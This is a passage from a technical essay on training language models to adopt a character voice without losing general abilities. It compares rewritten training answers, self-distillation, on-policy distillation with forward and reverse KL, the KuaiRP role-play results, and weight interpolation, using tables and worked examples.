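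The learning rate mattered about as much as the data. Lowering it by a factor of 200 cut Llama's loss with the reference answers from 34.7% to 1.6%, and Llama's Python score ended slightly above the original model's. Rewriting may therefore be most useful when training needs a high learning rate, as it may for a character.

Masking would be a poor way to protect a model during character training, because it would delete much of the character and leave the ordinary advice. The words that make an answer sound nonchalant are mostly ones that the original model wouldn't have chosen. For example, if the original model gives "Oh" a probability of 0.1, the mask removes it.

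### Mixing and softening the targets

Two methods from 2026 make finer changes to the training answers. *MIXSD* (2026) describes one in which the original model writes each answer token by token, using two prompts, one with the reference answer and one without. The model generates each token from the prompt without the reference answer with probability $\lambda$, and from the other prompt otherwise. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives something close to Yang and colleagues' rewriting.

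The researchers used this method to teach three Qwen3 models facts about fictional people and places. In the table, "facts" is the percentage of trained facts the model could recall, and "ability" is its average score on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

| Training answers | 1.7B facts | 1.7B ability | 4B facts | 4B ability | 8B facts | 8B ability |
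|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Reference | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
| Rewritten ($\lambda=0$) | 96 | 8.6 | 99 | 76.4 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Mixed ($\lambda=0.3$) | 100 | 39.9 | 94 | 74.3 | 99 | 70.0 |
| Mixed ($\lambda=0.5$) | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |

Rewriting preserved most of the ability of the two larger models, but the smallest did worse than it had with the reference answers. Mixing helped the smallest model most, though it still lost more than a quarter of its original score. Performance remained weakest on long mathematics problems. The 4B model's AIME score fell from 62.9% to 6.7% with reference answers, to 44.4% with rewrites and to 55.0% with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

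The short reference answers taught the 1.7B model to answer without reasoning, a habit that breezy character data might also teach. After training, it gave a bare answer to about 60% of MMLU questions, and it answered one arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley", one of the fictional places. When the researchers used longer, step-by-step reference answers to teach invented arithmetic operations, the two smaller models lost even more ability, and their scores fell to 3.2% and 16.6%.

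Mixing is likely to weaken a character more than it weakens a fact. At each token, the model learns from the blend $(1-\lambda)q+\lambda p$. If the character version opens with "Oh" 90% of the time and the default version 10%, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 gives a target of 66%. A fact can survive that dilution because the right name is still the most likely one, so a model that always picks the most likely token will produce it. But a character is weaker when its habits appear less often. The researchers also had software that rejected wrong answers and tried again up to ten times, and tone has no equally simple check.

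*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference text word for word and softens the targets instead. A teacher copy of the model is given the reference answer in its prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. The student is trained with a KL loss to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every position. Where the reference contains "weight", for instance, the teacher may also give some probability to "mass", which ordinary SFT would treat as wrong.

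The softer targets raised accuracy on new tool-use questions by 1 to 8 points across four models, compared with ordinary SFT on a tool-use dataset. They did little to prevent forgetting. Ordinary SFT had lowered the average score on five general tests by 2 to 5 points, and the softer targets recovered only 0.04 to 0.8 of a point. After training on recent news, two models kept slightly more ability than with SFT and one kept slightly less. Zhu and colleagues call the gains in retention modest. None of their general tests required long written reasoning.

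Their method left the foreign text in place, and most of the forgetting remained. This suggests that rewriting protects a model mainly by changing the text it learns from, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks. For character training, softer targets would keep a carefully written voice exactly as it was, but there is little sign that they would protect the model's abilities.

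### Surprising text is not always harmful

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was low when the training text had low perplexity. In the 2026 experiments on copied chat answers, however, perplexity only weakly predicted the damage. Both findings can hold because a model that rewrites a solution restores its own notation, headings and order of steps, which also makes the text less surprising. Comparing reference answers with rewrites therefore doesn't show whether the familiar style or the lower perplexity prevented forgetting. The number lists in the 2026 experiments separated the two, because they were surprising but had no reasoning style to copy, and they did much less harm.

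In the gradient formula, $1-p_y$ gives the size of the push on a token, but harm to general ability also depends on the push's direction. *MIXSD* reports a test of this across about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes. The distance the weights had moved hardly predicted forgetting, with correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for the three sizes. The correlations were higher, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, for how concentrated the movement was in sensitive weights, meaning those where a small change strongly affects the model's predictions.

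That evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers identified the sensitive weights using problems from the same five benchmarks on which they measured forgetting, so we should expect some correlation. There were also exceptions. For example, when the 8B model learned the arithmetic operations, mixing with $\lambda$ at 0.3 concentrated the changes in sensitive weights more than reference answers did, yet the model lost only 5.6 points of ability, compared with 18.7 with reference answers.

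Wu and colleagues' measurements also count against the idea that a model loses abilities because its weights move far during training. Gemma's weights moved about as far when it trained on rephrased Python answers as when it trained on the reference answers, but its performance on other tests fell by 3.2% instead of 38.2%.

Rewriting can increase the number of surprising tokens while reducing their share of the text. In the fictional-facts data for the 4B model, the reference answers contained 684 tokens that the original model gave a probability below about 0.7%, and the rewrites contained 1,621. But the rewrites were roughly ten times as long, so the share of surprising tokens fell from 33% to 7%. The rest of each rewrite was ordinary text in the model's own style, which probably worked much like self-written replay, correcting the model whenever it drifted from its original behavior.

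Perplexity is still useful as a warning. If a developer's character data has much higher perplexity than the model's own prompted answers, the reason may be that the data is written in someone else's style. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the data is safe.

### Distilling a character prompt

Character training can drop the reference answers altogether. The developer writes a description of the character, places it in the system prompt and has the original model answer a wide range of requests. The developer then deletes the description and fine-tunes the model to give the same answers without it. If $c$ is the description, $P_0$ the original model and $P_\theta$ the model in training, the average loss is lowest when

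$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid c,x).$$

The character-trained model then answers by default as the original model answers when someone tells it to play the part.

The researchers who studied copied chat answers ran a small test of this using a pirate style. Each model answered ordinary requests under a system prompt that told it to talk like a pirate, then trained on those answers with a normal system prompt. As a control, the researchers trained each model on its own normal answers. The pirate data caused little or no loss of ability on MMLU, MATH-500 and olympiad problems. It did lower scores on IFEval, which the researchers attribute to the pirate style itself. For example, a model that writes "Aye" fails an instruction to reply with only "yes" or "no".

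This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn a strong speaking style from text it wrote itself and keep its mathematical ability. It also fits the explanation based on reasoning style. Without the prompt, the model must be less likely to produce pirate talk than its normal answers, but it probably still set out its reasoning in its usual way when it wrote the pirate answers.

However, the researchers were interested in ability and don't report how strongly the trained models talked like pirates, so nobody can calculate $P$, the share of the character that survived. A pirate is also an easy character because it consists mostly of vocabulary. The result may not extend to a cautious or warm character, whose traits affect the model's conclusions as well as its wording.

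The drop in the average IFEval score can combine two kinds of failure. Some failures are part of the character, and a developer might accept them. Others would show that the model has become worse at following instructions. One way to tell them apart is to run the original model on IFEval with the pirate prompt. If it fails the same items, the trained model has learned the character faithfully and lost nothing else.

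The same approach could give cleaner DPO data than Maiya and colleagues' pairs, which two different models wrote. If the original model wrote both answers, one with the character description and one without, most of the difference between them would come from the character. However, the preferred answers might be less vivid than a larger teacher's.

### The limits of acting

A model trained on its own role-play can only learn a character it can already play. This limits the values it can learn. Lai and colleagues' models, for instance, usually stayed ethical even when told to play a role that called for unethical answers, so training on those answers would reinforce what the models already do. Small models may also play subtle characters crudely, and the training would copy the crudeness.

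Sampling many answers and keeping the best can produce better training answers than sampling only one. Suppose a model gives a convincing in-character answer only 10% of the time. In 32 independent attempts, it will produce at least one for about 97% of prompts, since $1-0.9^{32}\approx0.97$. Wu and colleagues used the same number of attempts to find correct solutions. Preparing Llama's Python data this way took almost 17 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with 37 minutes for rephrasing. Sampling also can't find an answer that the model never gives, and selection requires a judge of how well each answer fits the character, who may favour exaggerated answers.

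A model prompted to play a character may make mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise make. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, even a prompt to be warm tended to raise error rates. Fine-tuning the model on its replies to such a prompt would train it to make those errors without the prompt. A developer could ask factual questions with known answers and discard any reply that gets them wrong, much as Yang and colleagues' filter does for mathematics. Discarding a wrong reply is better here than replacing it with another model's answer, which would bring back that model's style. But discarding removes hard questions more often than easy ones, so the developer may need to generate more replies to the hard ones.

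### Flattened voices and altered content

When developers already have good character answers, perhaps written by people or a larger model, the instruction to "write your own response" can lead the model to remove the voice they want to teach. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt asks for three types of machine learning algorithm, and the reference answer names them in one sentence. The rewritten answer begins "I can name three types of machine learning algorithms as follows" and defines each one in a numbered list. Rewriting could just as easily turn a nonchalant answer about a barking dog back into a list of local ordinances.

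Indirect evidence suggests that this carries over into the trained model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly, a set of general instructions with answers, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The original Llama won 66% of the comparisons. After training on the reference answers it won 22%, and after training on rewrites it won 58% or 62%, depending on the wording of the rewriting instruction. Training on rewrites therefore preserved most of the model's helpfulness, but the result also suggests that it taught the model much less of the dataset's manner, which is what a character developer needs it to learn.

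In the closest measurement for character traits, de la Fuente and Conmy found that a model's own rewrites produced weaker traits than GPT-4.1's did. Those traits were values, such as concern for animal suffering. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a distinctive voice, such as sarcasm, or for telling the model to preserve that voice when rewriting.

Rewriting can change facts as well as tone. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer correctly explains that a Python slice stops before its second number. The rewritten answer claims that `a[1:3:2]` returns the items at positions 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only the item at position 1. Mistakes in the original can also remain, as when both versions of an answer list Tennessee as a city. Wu and colleagues warn that rephrasing is prone to hallucinations. They removed rephrased solutions with wrong final answers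 but didn't check the intermediate reasoning. Neither paper reports how often the content changed.

Some rewrites contain phrases left over from the rewriting procedure. One of Yang and colleagues' rewritten mathematics solutions opens with "Here is the response:", and a model trained on many such answers could pick up the phrase. Character prompts may leave similar phrases, such as "I will now speak as a pirate" at the start of a reply.

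Developers can measure most of these problems before fine-tuning. They can score the reference answers, the rewrites and the model's default answers with the same trait measure. If the references score 70, the default answers 10 and the rewrites 40, rewriting has removed half of the difference between the character and the default model, and training on the rewrites is unlikely to restore it. Developers can also check a sample of the rewrites for changed advice and wrong facts. If the voice is too weak, they can revise the instruction and generate the data again, which costs far less than finding the problem after training.

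## Distilling a character through the model's own responses

Rewriting the answers before fine-tuning produces training text that suits the original model. But each update changes the model while the text stays the same, so the text suits the model less as training goes on. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the model write new answers throughout training. A teacher model scores every token of those answers, and training moves the model towards the teacher.

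### How each training step works

The model in training is the student, and each step has three parts:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher is nonchalant and the student opens its answer about the barking dog with "While". The teacher assigns "While" a low probability, so the update makes that opening less likely. Where the two models assign similar probabilities, the update changes little.

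For a student $\pi_\theta$ and a teacher $\pi_T$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is some form of KL divergence. The method is "on-policy" because the answer $y$ comes from the student's current output (its policy) and not from a fixed dataset.

Finished character answers contain no slips into the model's neutral voice, so SFT on them doesn't teach the model how to recover from one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own training answers and makes those slips, and the teacher's scores train it to return to character. This might reduce the relapses that Maiya and colleagues saw after a neutral first turn, although they didn't try it.

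A fixed teacher also corrects drift. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), researchers ran SFT on Qwen3 32B with the model's own unedited answers. In theory this should have changed nothing on average, but the IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that each small batch differs by chance from the model's average output, so each update shifts the model slightly and the stored answers no longer match it. In on-policy distillation, drifting away from the teacher raises the loss, and later updates pull the student back.

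The teacher can be the original model with a description of the character in its prompt. This teacher keeps the original's abilities, except where playing the character causes mistakes. The teacher can also be a copy trained on the character, which may portray it more vividly but may have lost some ability. The student won't necessarily inherit that loss, because the teacher only scores answers to the prompts the developer chose.

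### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, weights each token by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$, weights it by the student's. In this invented example, a nonchalant teacher and two possible students choose between three opening words:

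| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh" | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| "Hey" | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| "While" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | | 1.24 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Student A always sounds nonchalant but opens nearly every answer with "Oh". Forward KL penalizes it heavily for almost never using "Hey". Student B uses both nonchalant openings but starts with the neutral "While" 30% of the time, and reverse KL penalizes Student B more. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have zero divergence under both, so the choice matters when the student can't match the teacher or when training stops early. Reverse KL could then produce a repetitive character, and forward KL could produce one that sometimes slips out of character.

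Many developers estimate reverse KL from the single token that the student sampled. That token's reward is $\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$, which requires only one probability from the teacher. Forward KL also requires the teacher's probabilities for other tokens, and software usually keeps only those of the most likely tokens.

### KuaiRP

The most informative test with characters is in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The models play characters in a game, and a system prompt describes each role, so they aren't trained to have a default character. But the developers measured both role-play and tool use after every stage of training, which is rare.

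The developers started from Qwen3 8B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 25 characters, 12 from a novel and 13 invented to fit its world, while a smaller Qwen model played the users. The developers ran SFT on these conversations, updating all the weights. They then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that had the right format, a moderate length and little repetition. The resulting model was the teacher, and the original Qwen3 8B was the student. They distilled using the sampled form of reverse KL. The table gives scores in percent.

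| Test | Original | After SFT | Teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, overall | 24.83 | 12.53 | 12.55 | 24.83 |
| A single call | 75.83 | 71.92 | 71.33 | 75.17 |
| Parallel calls | 93.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.0 |
| Parallel calls, choosing among functions | 89.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| Making no call when no function fits | 79.69 | 8.96 | 9.00 | 81.64 |
| Character consistency in the game's world | 85.14 | 90.92 | 90.61 | 90.12 |
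| Resisting attempts to break the role | 42.49 | 73.51 | 74.68 | 78.50 |
| Knowledge of the game's world | 1.90 | 38.10 | 34.29 | 9.52 |

After SFT, the model could still make a single function call almost as well as before. But it almost never made several calls at once, and it usually called a function even when none fitted. It seems to have learned to make exactly one call. The SFT conversations included some tool calls, which would explain this if nearly all of them were single calls.

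The distilled student learned the roles without picking up this habit, even though its teacher had it. This shows that a model can learn role-play from a damaged teacher and keep its own tool use. Kuaishou's developers conclude that the damage from SFT is reversible, but their experiment doesn't quite show that, because the student was a fresh copy that had never been damaged.

Some results also changed even though the overall scores were identical at 24.83. The student did worse than the original at choosing among functions for parallel calls, and better at making no call when no function fitted. The drop may be noise, since the scores suggest that the student made nine more mistakes on a test of 200 questions. In every column, the overall score equals a tenth of the sum of three sub-scores, so it could not have exceeded 30, and the full benchmark's multi-turn tasks seem to have contributed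 nothing to it.

### How much of the character survived

Taking the teacher as the unprotected model, the student's share of the shift in character consistency is

$$P=\frac{90.12-85.14}{90.61-85.14}\approx0.91.$$

The student seems to have kept about nine-tenths of the gain, but the estimate is rough. The developers report standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.0 points over five runs, several times the half-point gap between student and teacher. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives each average a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, which leads to a standard error of about 0.19 for $P$. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from half the gain to more than all of it. If the five runs were repeated tests of the same trained models, the uncertainty is larger, because retraining the models could also change the scores.

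The scores for resisting attempts to break the role are more convincing because training changed them far more. The teacher scored 32 points higher than the original model and the student scored 36 points higher than the original, for a $P$ of 1.12. The report gives no deviations for this test.

On a broader set of characters, the teacher scored only 0.72 points higher than the original, so $P$ would mean very little. The developers repeated the work on Qwen3.5 9B and found no stable improvement. They say this newer model already played characters very consistently, so it had little to gain from their training data.

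It's unclear how much of the protection came from training on the student's own answers. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than distillation did, and the developers report no SFT run at the lower rate. They also didn't run SFT on answers written by the teacher, which would have tested whether the student needed to write its own.

The developers ran all of these tests themselves and designed all but the function-calling benchmark. The tests measured tool use, not mathematics, so they can't show whether distillation prevents the damage to long solutions that other researchers found after training on copied chat answers.

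### Facts that the student never samples

After distillation, the student answered 9.52% of questions about the game's world correctly, compared with 34.29% for its teacher. Judging by these percentages, the test may have had 210 questions, in which case the student got 20 right and the teacher 72.

Suppose a character comes from an invented village called Varn. When asked where it comes from, the teacher gives "Varn" a probability of 0.90 and "London" and "Paris" 0.05 each. The student gives "London" 0.500, "Paris" 0.499 and "Varn" 0.001, so it will answer "Varn" about once in a thousand tries. The rest of the time, it answers "London" or "Paris", and the update only makes that answer less likely. The lost probability is shared among the other words in proportion to what they already have, so lowering "London" mostly raises "Paris", and lowering "Paris" then raises "London" again.

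Computing reverse KL over all three words instead of sampling one barely helps. The gradient on the logit of word $j$ is

$$\pi_\theta(j)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j)}{\pi_T(j)}-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\right],$$

and its size is only 0.009 for "Varn", because the student's tiny probability multiplies everything else. With forward KL, the gradient is $\pi_\theta(j)-\pi_T(j)$, with a size of 0.899, about a hundred times stronger. A name made of several rare tokens is harder still for the sampled method, since the student would have to produce all of them in the right order by chance.

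A tone of voice is much easier to teach this way. The original model already opens some answers with "Oh", so the student samples it often enough for training to reinforce it. This would explain why the KuaiRP student learned to play the characters but didn't learn the facts about their world. Similarly, the abstract of *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that in successful runs, the student and teacher came to share a small set of tokens that held 97% to 99% of the probability.

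Kuaishou's developers added a second stage to teach the facts, using forward KL over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. They used this stronger method only on prompts about the game's world because it tended to overfit and weaken the role-play. The student's knowledge score rose to 32.86%. Its overall function-calling score stayed at 24.78%, and its character consistency was 92.08%.

This stage also gave less weight to tokens that came after the student had diverged from what the teacher would write. The teacher is unlikely to produce such text, so its predictions about what comes next may be unreliable. Each token's weight was $e^{-0.1c}$, where $c$ is the total divergence over the earlier tokens, with a floor of 0.05. The report attributes the restored knowledge to this weighting, but the student scored 32.86% with or without it, so forward KL on targeted prompts seems to have been enough.

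Even with forward KL, the student learns only at points it reaches during training. If no training conversation turns to the character's home, Varn, the student won't learn about it. For a character with a detailed biography, developers need prompts that bring up each important fact.

### Learning from a prompted copy

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student model without a system prompt to match a frozen teacher that had one. Their prompts gave instructions for answering medical questions and recognizing harmful text, rather than describing a character. Llama 3.2 3B answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Offline distillation raised its score without the prompt to 71.0%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 76.3%. The students beat the prompted model, so they must have gained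 from practising on medical questions as well as from absorbing the prompt.

On-policy training also caused slightly less forgetting. When Qwen3 1.7B learned advice for a navigation game, its IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 65.1% with offline distillation, but only to 67.1% with on-policy distillation. When Qwen3 8B learned advice for mathematics problems, its IFEval score hardly changed with either method. After a small Qwen model learned a safety prompt, the on-policy version scored about four points higher on medical questions than the offline one. These benefits are modest, partly because offline distillation did little harm.

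In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a different prompt for each question. Each prompt included an example answer and an instruction for the teacher to respond in its own way. The student received only the question. For character training, a person could write the example answers in character.

The researchers tested whether a model with an example in its prompt made a good teacher. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B made the correct tool call 42% of the time without the example and 100% of the time with it. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original than a model trained on the examples by supervised fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26, so the student had to change less to match it.

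Shenfeld and colleagues then taught the model science questions, tool use or medical reasoning. Of the methods they tested, only theirs improved the new skill without significantly lowering the average score on six general benchmarks. On the tool-use task, offline training on the same teacher's answers worked less well, so the gain didn't come from the teacher alone. None of the six benchmarks required long written mathematics.

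They also trained a reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B Think, on medical answers that, like much character data, included no reasoning:

| Training | Medical accuracy (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 43.7 | 4,180 |

SFT taught the model to write less, and its accuracy fell. The prompted teacher still reasoned before answering, so the student mostly did too. A character prompt could preserve reasoning in the same way, unless the character is too impatient to reason before answering.

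The method also taught new facts, which seems at odds with the KuaiRP result. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the student answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. But the teacher had seen both the relevant article and the answer to each question. When the teacher saw only the article, the student reached only 75%. The researchers also say that forward KL worked best in practice, although their theory favours reverse KL. That fits the explanation that forward KL can teach words the student would almost never choose.

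### Choosing and controlling the teacher

If the student and teacher share the same weights, each update to the student also changes its teacher. Both research groups found this unstable. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a box-pushing puzzle, the student won 53.9% of games when its teacher was frozen and 18.8% when the teacher changed with every update. Shenfeld and colleagues also found a frozen teacher stable, but their student learned more from a teacher whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's.

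A frozen teacher is probably safer for a character because it gives the training a fixed end point. If a student becomes more sarcastic, a copy of it with a sarcastic prompt may become more sarcastic still, and a target based on that copy would keep moving towards caricature. *iSDFT* (2026), a proposed refinement of the method, notes that the standard version takes the teacher's behaviour as the complete target, not just as a direction to move in, so a developer who wants a mild character needs a mild teacher.

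As with offline distillation, the original model must already be able to play the character. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on science questions their method did worse than SFT for a model with three billion weights, but beat it by four points at seven billion and by seven points at 14 billion. They had trouble teaching a model that didn't write out its reasoning to start doing so, and say that such fundamental changes in how a model writes are hard to make with their method. A strong accent may be easier to teach, but nobody has established how hard a complete personality is.

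Leftover phrases, such as "Based on the text..." when there is no text, are a problem here too. The researchers suppressed them by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. That fix would discard useful training signal for a character whose voice is strongest in the first words, such as "Oh man" or "Aye". Changing the teacher's prompt or filtering for known phrases would be better.

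On-policy training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Developers may also need several attempts to find a good character description. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, from researchers at Apple, reports that the best context for the teacher depends on the student's size and the task.

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* argues that much of the improvement in reasoning comes from suppressing unlikely tokens that the student sampled, which can happen even without useful guidance from a teacher. A student's mathematics score could therefore hold steady despite a real loss of ability, because the student makes fewer random errors. Testing both models with the most likely token chosen every time would help separate the two effects.

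### Using the original model as the teacher

On-policy distillation can also repair a model after ordinary fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3 8B on internal company documents, which taught it new facts but made it worse at following instructions. The researchers then used the original Qwen3 8B as the teacher on general chat prompts:

| Model | Company knowledge (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
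| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The mixed version after distillation | 41 | 83 |

The original model had written the answers in the chat data, so mixing in that data was already a form of replay. Still, no mixture fully preserved the IFEval score. Distillation recovered four of the six lost points, and the model's knowledge of the company also improved. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same repair after supervised fine-tuning and recovered only some of the lost abilities.

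The repair worked well here because company facts rarely affect ordinary chat. A character affects most ordinary chat, so repairing a character-trained model this way carries the same risk as replaying neutral answers. A developer could limit the repair to mathematics problems and tool calls, or give the original model a description of the character while it scores the chat. No published test of either option measures both the recovered abilities and $P$.

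### A theory of why less is forgotten

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation that represents reasoning as a walk through a graph, where each point is a state such as an equation or a statement. The points form clusters. Moves within a cluster are routine, like rearranging an equation, while moves between clusters are the difficult steps that solve the problem.

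In their model, SFT trains every move in a worked solution, including the routine ones. In self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists only the difficult moves, and training changes the student's probabilities only at the points where those moves begin.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, learning later tasks by self-distillation never lowers the probability of a correct difficult move from an earlier task. SFT, by contrast, drives the probability of old solutions that conflict with the new task towards zero. Suppose a model solves an old task in ten equally likely ways, and six conflict with the new task. After enough SFT, its success rate on the old task could be no higher than about 40%.

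The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that related tasks never require different difficult moves from the same point. The second is that the original model reliably reaches the right points and already gives each difficult move some small probability. The first assumption may fit a humorous character, which can make jokes and still solve an equation in the usual way. It fits an impulsive character less well, because jumping to a conclusion conflicts with working carefully.

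The model's more important simplification is that each possible move has its own set of weights, so training one move can leave the others untouched. Real language models don't separate their weights this way. Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3 1.7B on algebra and then on probability. It kept its algebra skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with SFT. However, they designed the experiment to keep the changes local by applying each hint at a single wrong turn and capping its effect.

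On-policy distillation can cause forgetting. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled a medical prompt into Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model's accuracy at recognizing harmful text fell substantially as training continued.

The theory also predicts a failure that ordinary tests could miss. A student that almost never reaches some state during training can do well from the usual starting point but fail when it has to continue from that state. Similarly, a character trained only on single questions might be clear in the first reply but weaken by the tenth, because the student never wrote a tenth reply in training. Including long conversations in the training prompts would be a sensible precaution.

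### Restoring the prompt after training

Once a model has learned the behaviour in a prompt through distillation, adding the prompt again often reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues found this in eight of 14 combinations of model and task, using prompts for medical questions, safety, games and mathematics.

For example, before training, the medical prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and only 65.3% with it. Of the questions it answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it. In one game, 41.2% of the wins without the prompt became losses with it, but some would have done so anyway because each game involved random sampling.

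The likely cause is that the student never sees the prompt during training, so the loss doesn't constrain how it behaves when the prompt is restored. The researchers added a KL penalty that keeps the model's output with the prompt close to its output without it. This raised Llama's accuracy with the prompt to 75.3% and cut the share of overturned answers to 1.6%. The penalty reduced such harm in 12 of the 14 combinations. But in one game where the prompt was still useful after training, it lowered the win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

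They measured accuracy, not character, but developers of character-trained models could easily run into the same problem. A company might leave its old character prompt in place after training, or a customer might paste in a similar one. The character could then turn into a caricature, or the model could give worse answers. Developers should measure ability and persona strength with and without the prompt. If they add the penalty, they should also check that the model still follows reasonable requests to change its tone, since training it to ignore one character prompt might make it less responsive to others.

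## Interpolating and merging weights

Replay and distillation change how a model trains. Weight interpolation starts after training has finished and undoes part of it. The developer picks a point on the straight line between the original model's weights and the character-trained model's:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{character}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the character-trained model, and 0.5 sets every weight halfway between its values in the two models. The bracketed difference is the task vector. Interpolation needs no data or further training, so trying another value of $\alpha$ takes little more than testing the result.

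Moving the weights halfway back to the original model might leave half the character and half the damage to general abilities. Interpolation is only worthwhile if it reduces the damage faster than it weakens the character.

### Why the damage can shrink faster

Call the task vector $\delta$. Near the original model, the loss on general problems is roughly

$$L_{\text{gen}}(\alpha)\approx L_{\text{gen}}(0)+\alpha\,g\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

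where $g$ is the gradient of the general loss at the original model and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. If the original model sits at a minimum of the general loss, $g$ is zero and the middle term disappears. If the loss is also exactly quadratic along the line, the damage at $\alpha$ is $\alpha^2$ times the damage at 1.

Now suppose the trait score rises in proportion to $\alpha$. Then $P$, the share of the character that survives, equals $\alpha$:

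| $\alpha$ | Character kept | Damage kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% |

Near the original weights, a model's loss on general tasks is shaped roughly like the bottom of a bowl. Moving the weights toward the fine-tuned ones therefore harms general abilities little at first and most at the end. Interpolation stops partway, which avoids the most harmful part of the move.

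### Where the argument breaks down

The original model may not be at a minimum of the general loss. It is if we measure that loss as KL divergence from the original model, since KL divergence can't go below zero. But nobody has trained the original model until it could get no better at competition mathematics, for example, so $g$ needn't be zero for that loss. Suppose the full step does 10 units of damage, 8 from the linear term and 2 from the quadratic one. Half the step then gives half the character and does 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 units of damage, which is almost half. The linear term can also be negative, in which case a small step towards the character makes the model slightly better at mathematics.

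The approximation also gets worse as the step gets longer. If fine-tuning has moved the weights far enough, the loss can be higher in the middle of the line than at either end. Two models may solve the same problem through different internal computations, and a model with their average weights may carry out neither.

The trait may not be linear in $\alpha$ either. Suppose interpolation changes the log-odds of a word linearly. If character training raised the probability of opening with "Oh" from 10% to 90%, the probability at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 50%, and $P$ is 0.5 as hoped. If training raised it from 1% to 50%, the probability at $\alpha = 0.5$ is only about 9%, and $P$ is 0.17. The developer would then keep a quarter of the damage but only a sixth of the character. If the software always picks the most likely word, the trait can be absent up to some value of $\alpha$ and then appear all at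 once.

Accuracy may not change in step with the loss. On a question with two options, if the right answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.41 and the score stays the same, whereas a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04 but makes the answer wrong. A benchmark score could therefore stay flat over much of the line and then drop suddenly.

Interpolation can still help with long solutions. In the earlier 50-step example, a drop in per-step accuracy from 99% to 98% cut the chance of success from 61% to 36%. If the extra errors grow with $\alpha^2$, the midpoint gets 98.75% of steps right and succeeds 53% of the time, which is less than a third of the full drop. The effect is harder to predict when the damage comes from an unfamiliar reasoning style, as it seemed to in the experiments on copied chat answers. The model may switch from one style to the other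 at some value of $\alpha$ instead of blending them, so interpolation could restore most of the lost score or almost none of it, depending on where the switch occurs.

### Scaling a LoRA adapter

With a LoRA adapter, interpolation is especially simple. The trained weights are $W_0+BA$, so $W_0+\alpha BA$ is exactly the interpolated model. The developer must scale the product, because scaling both factors gives

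$$(\alpha B)(\alpha A)=\alpha^2BA,$$

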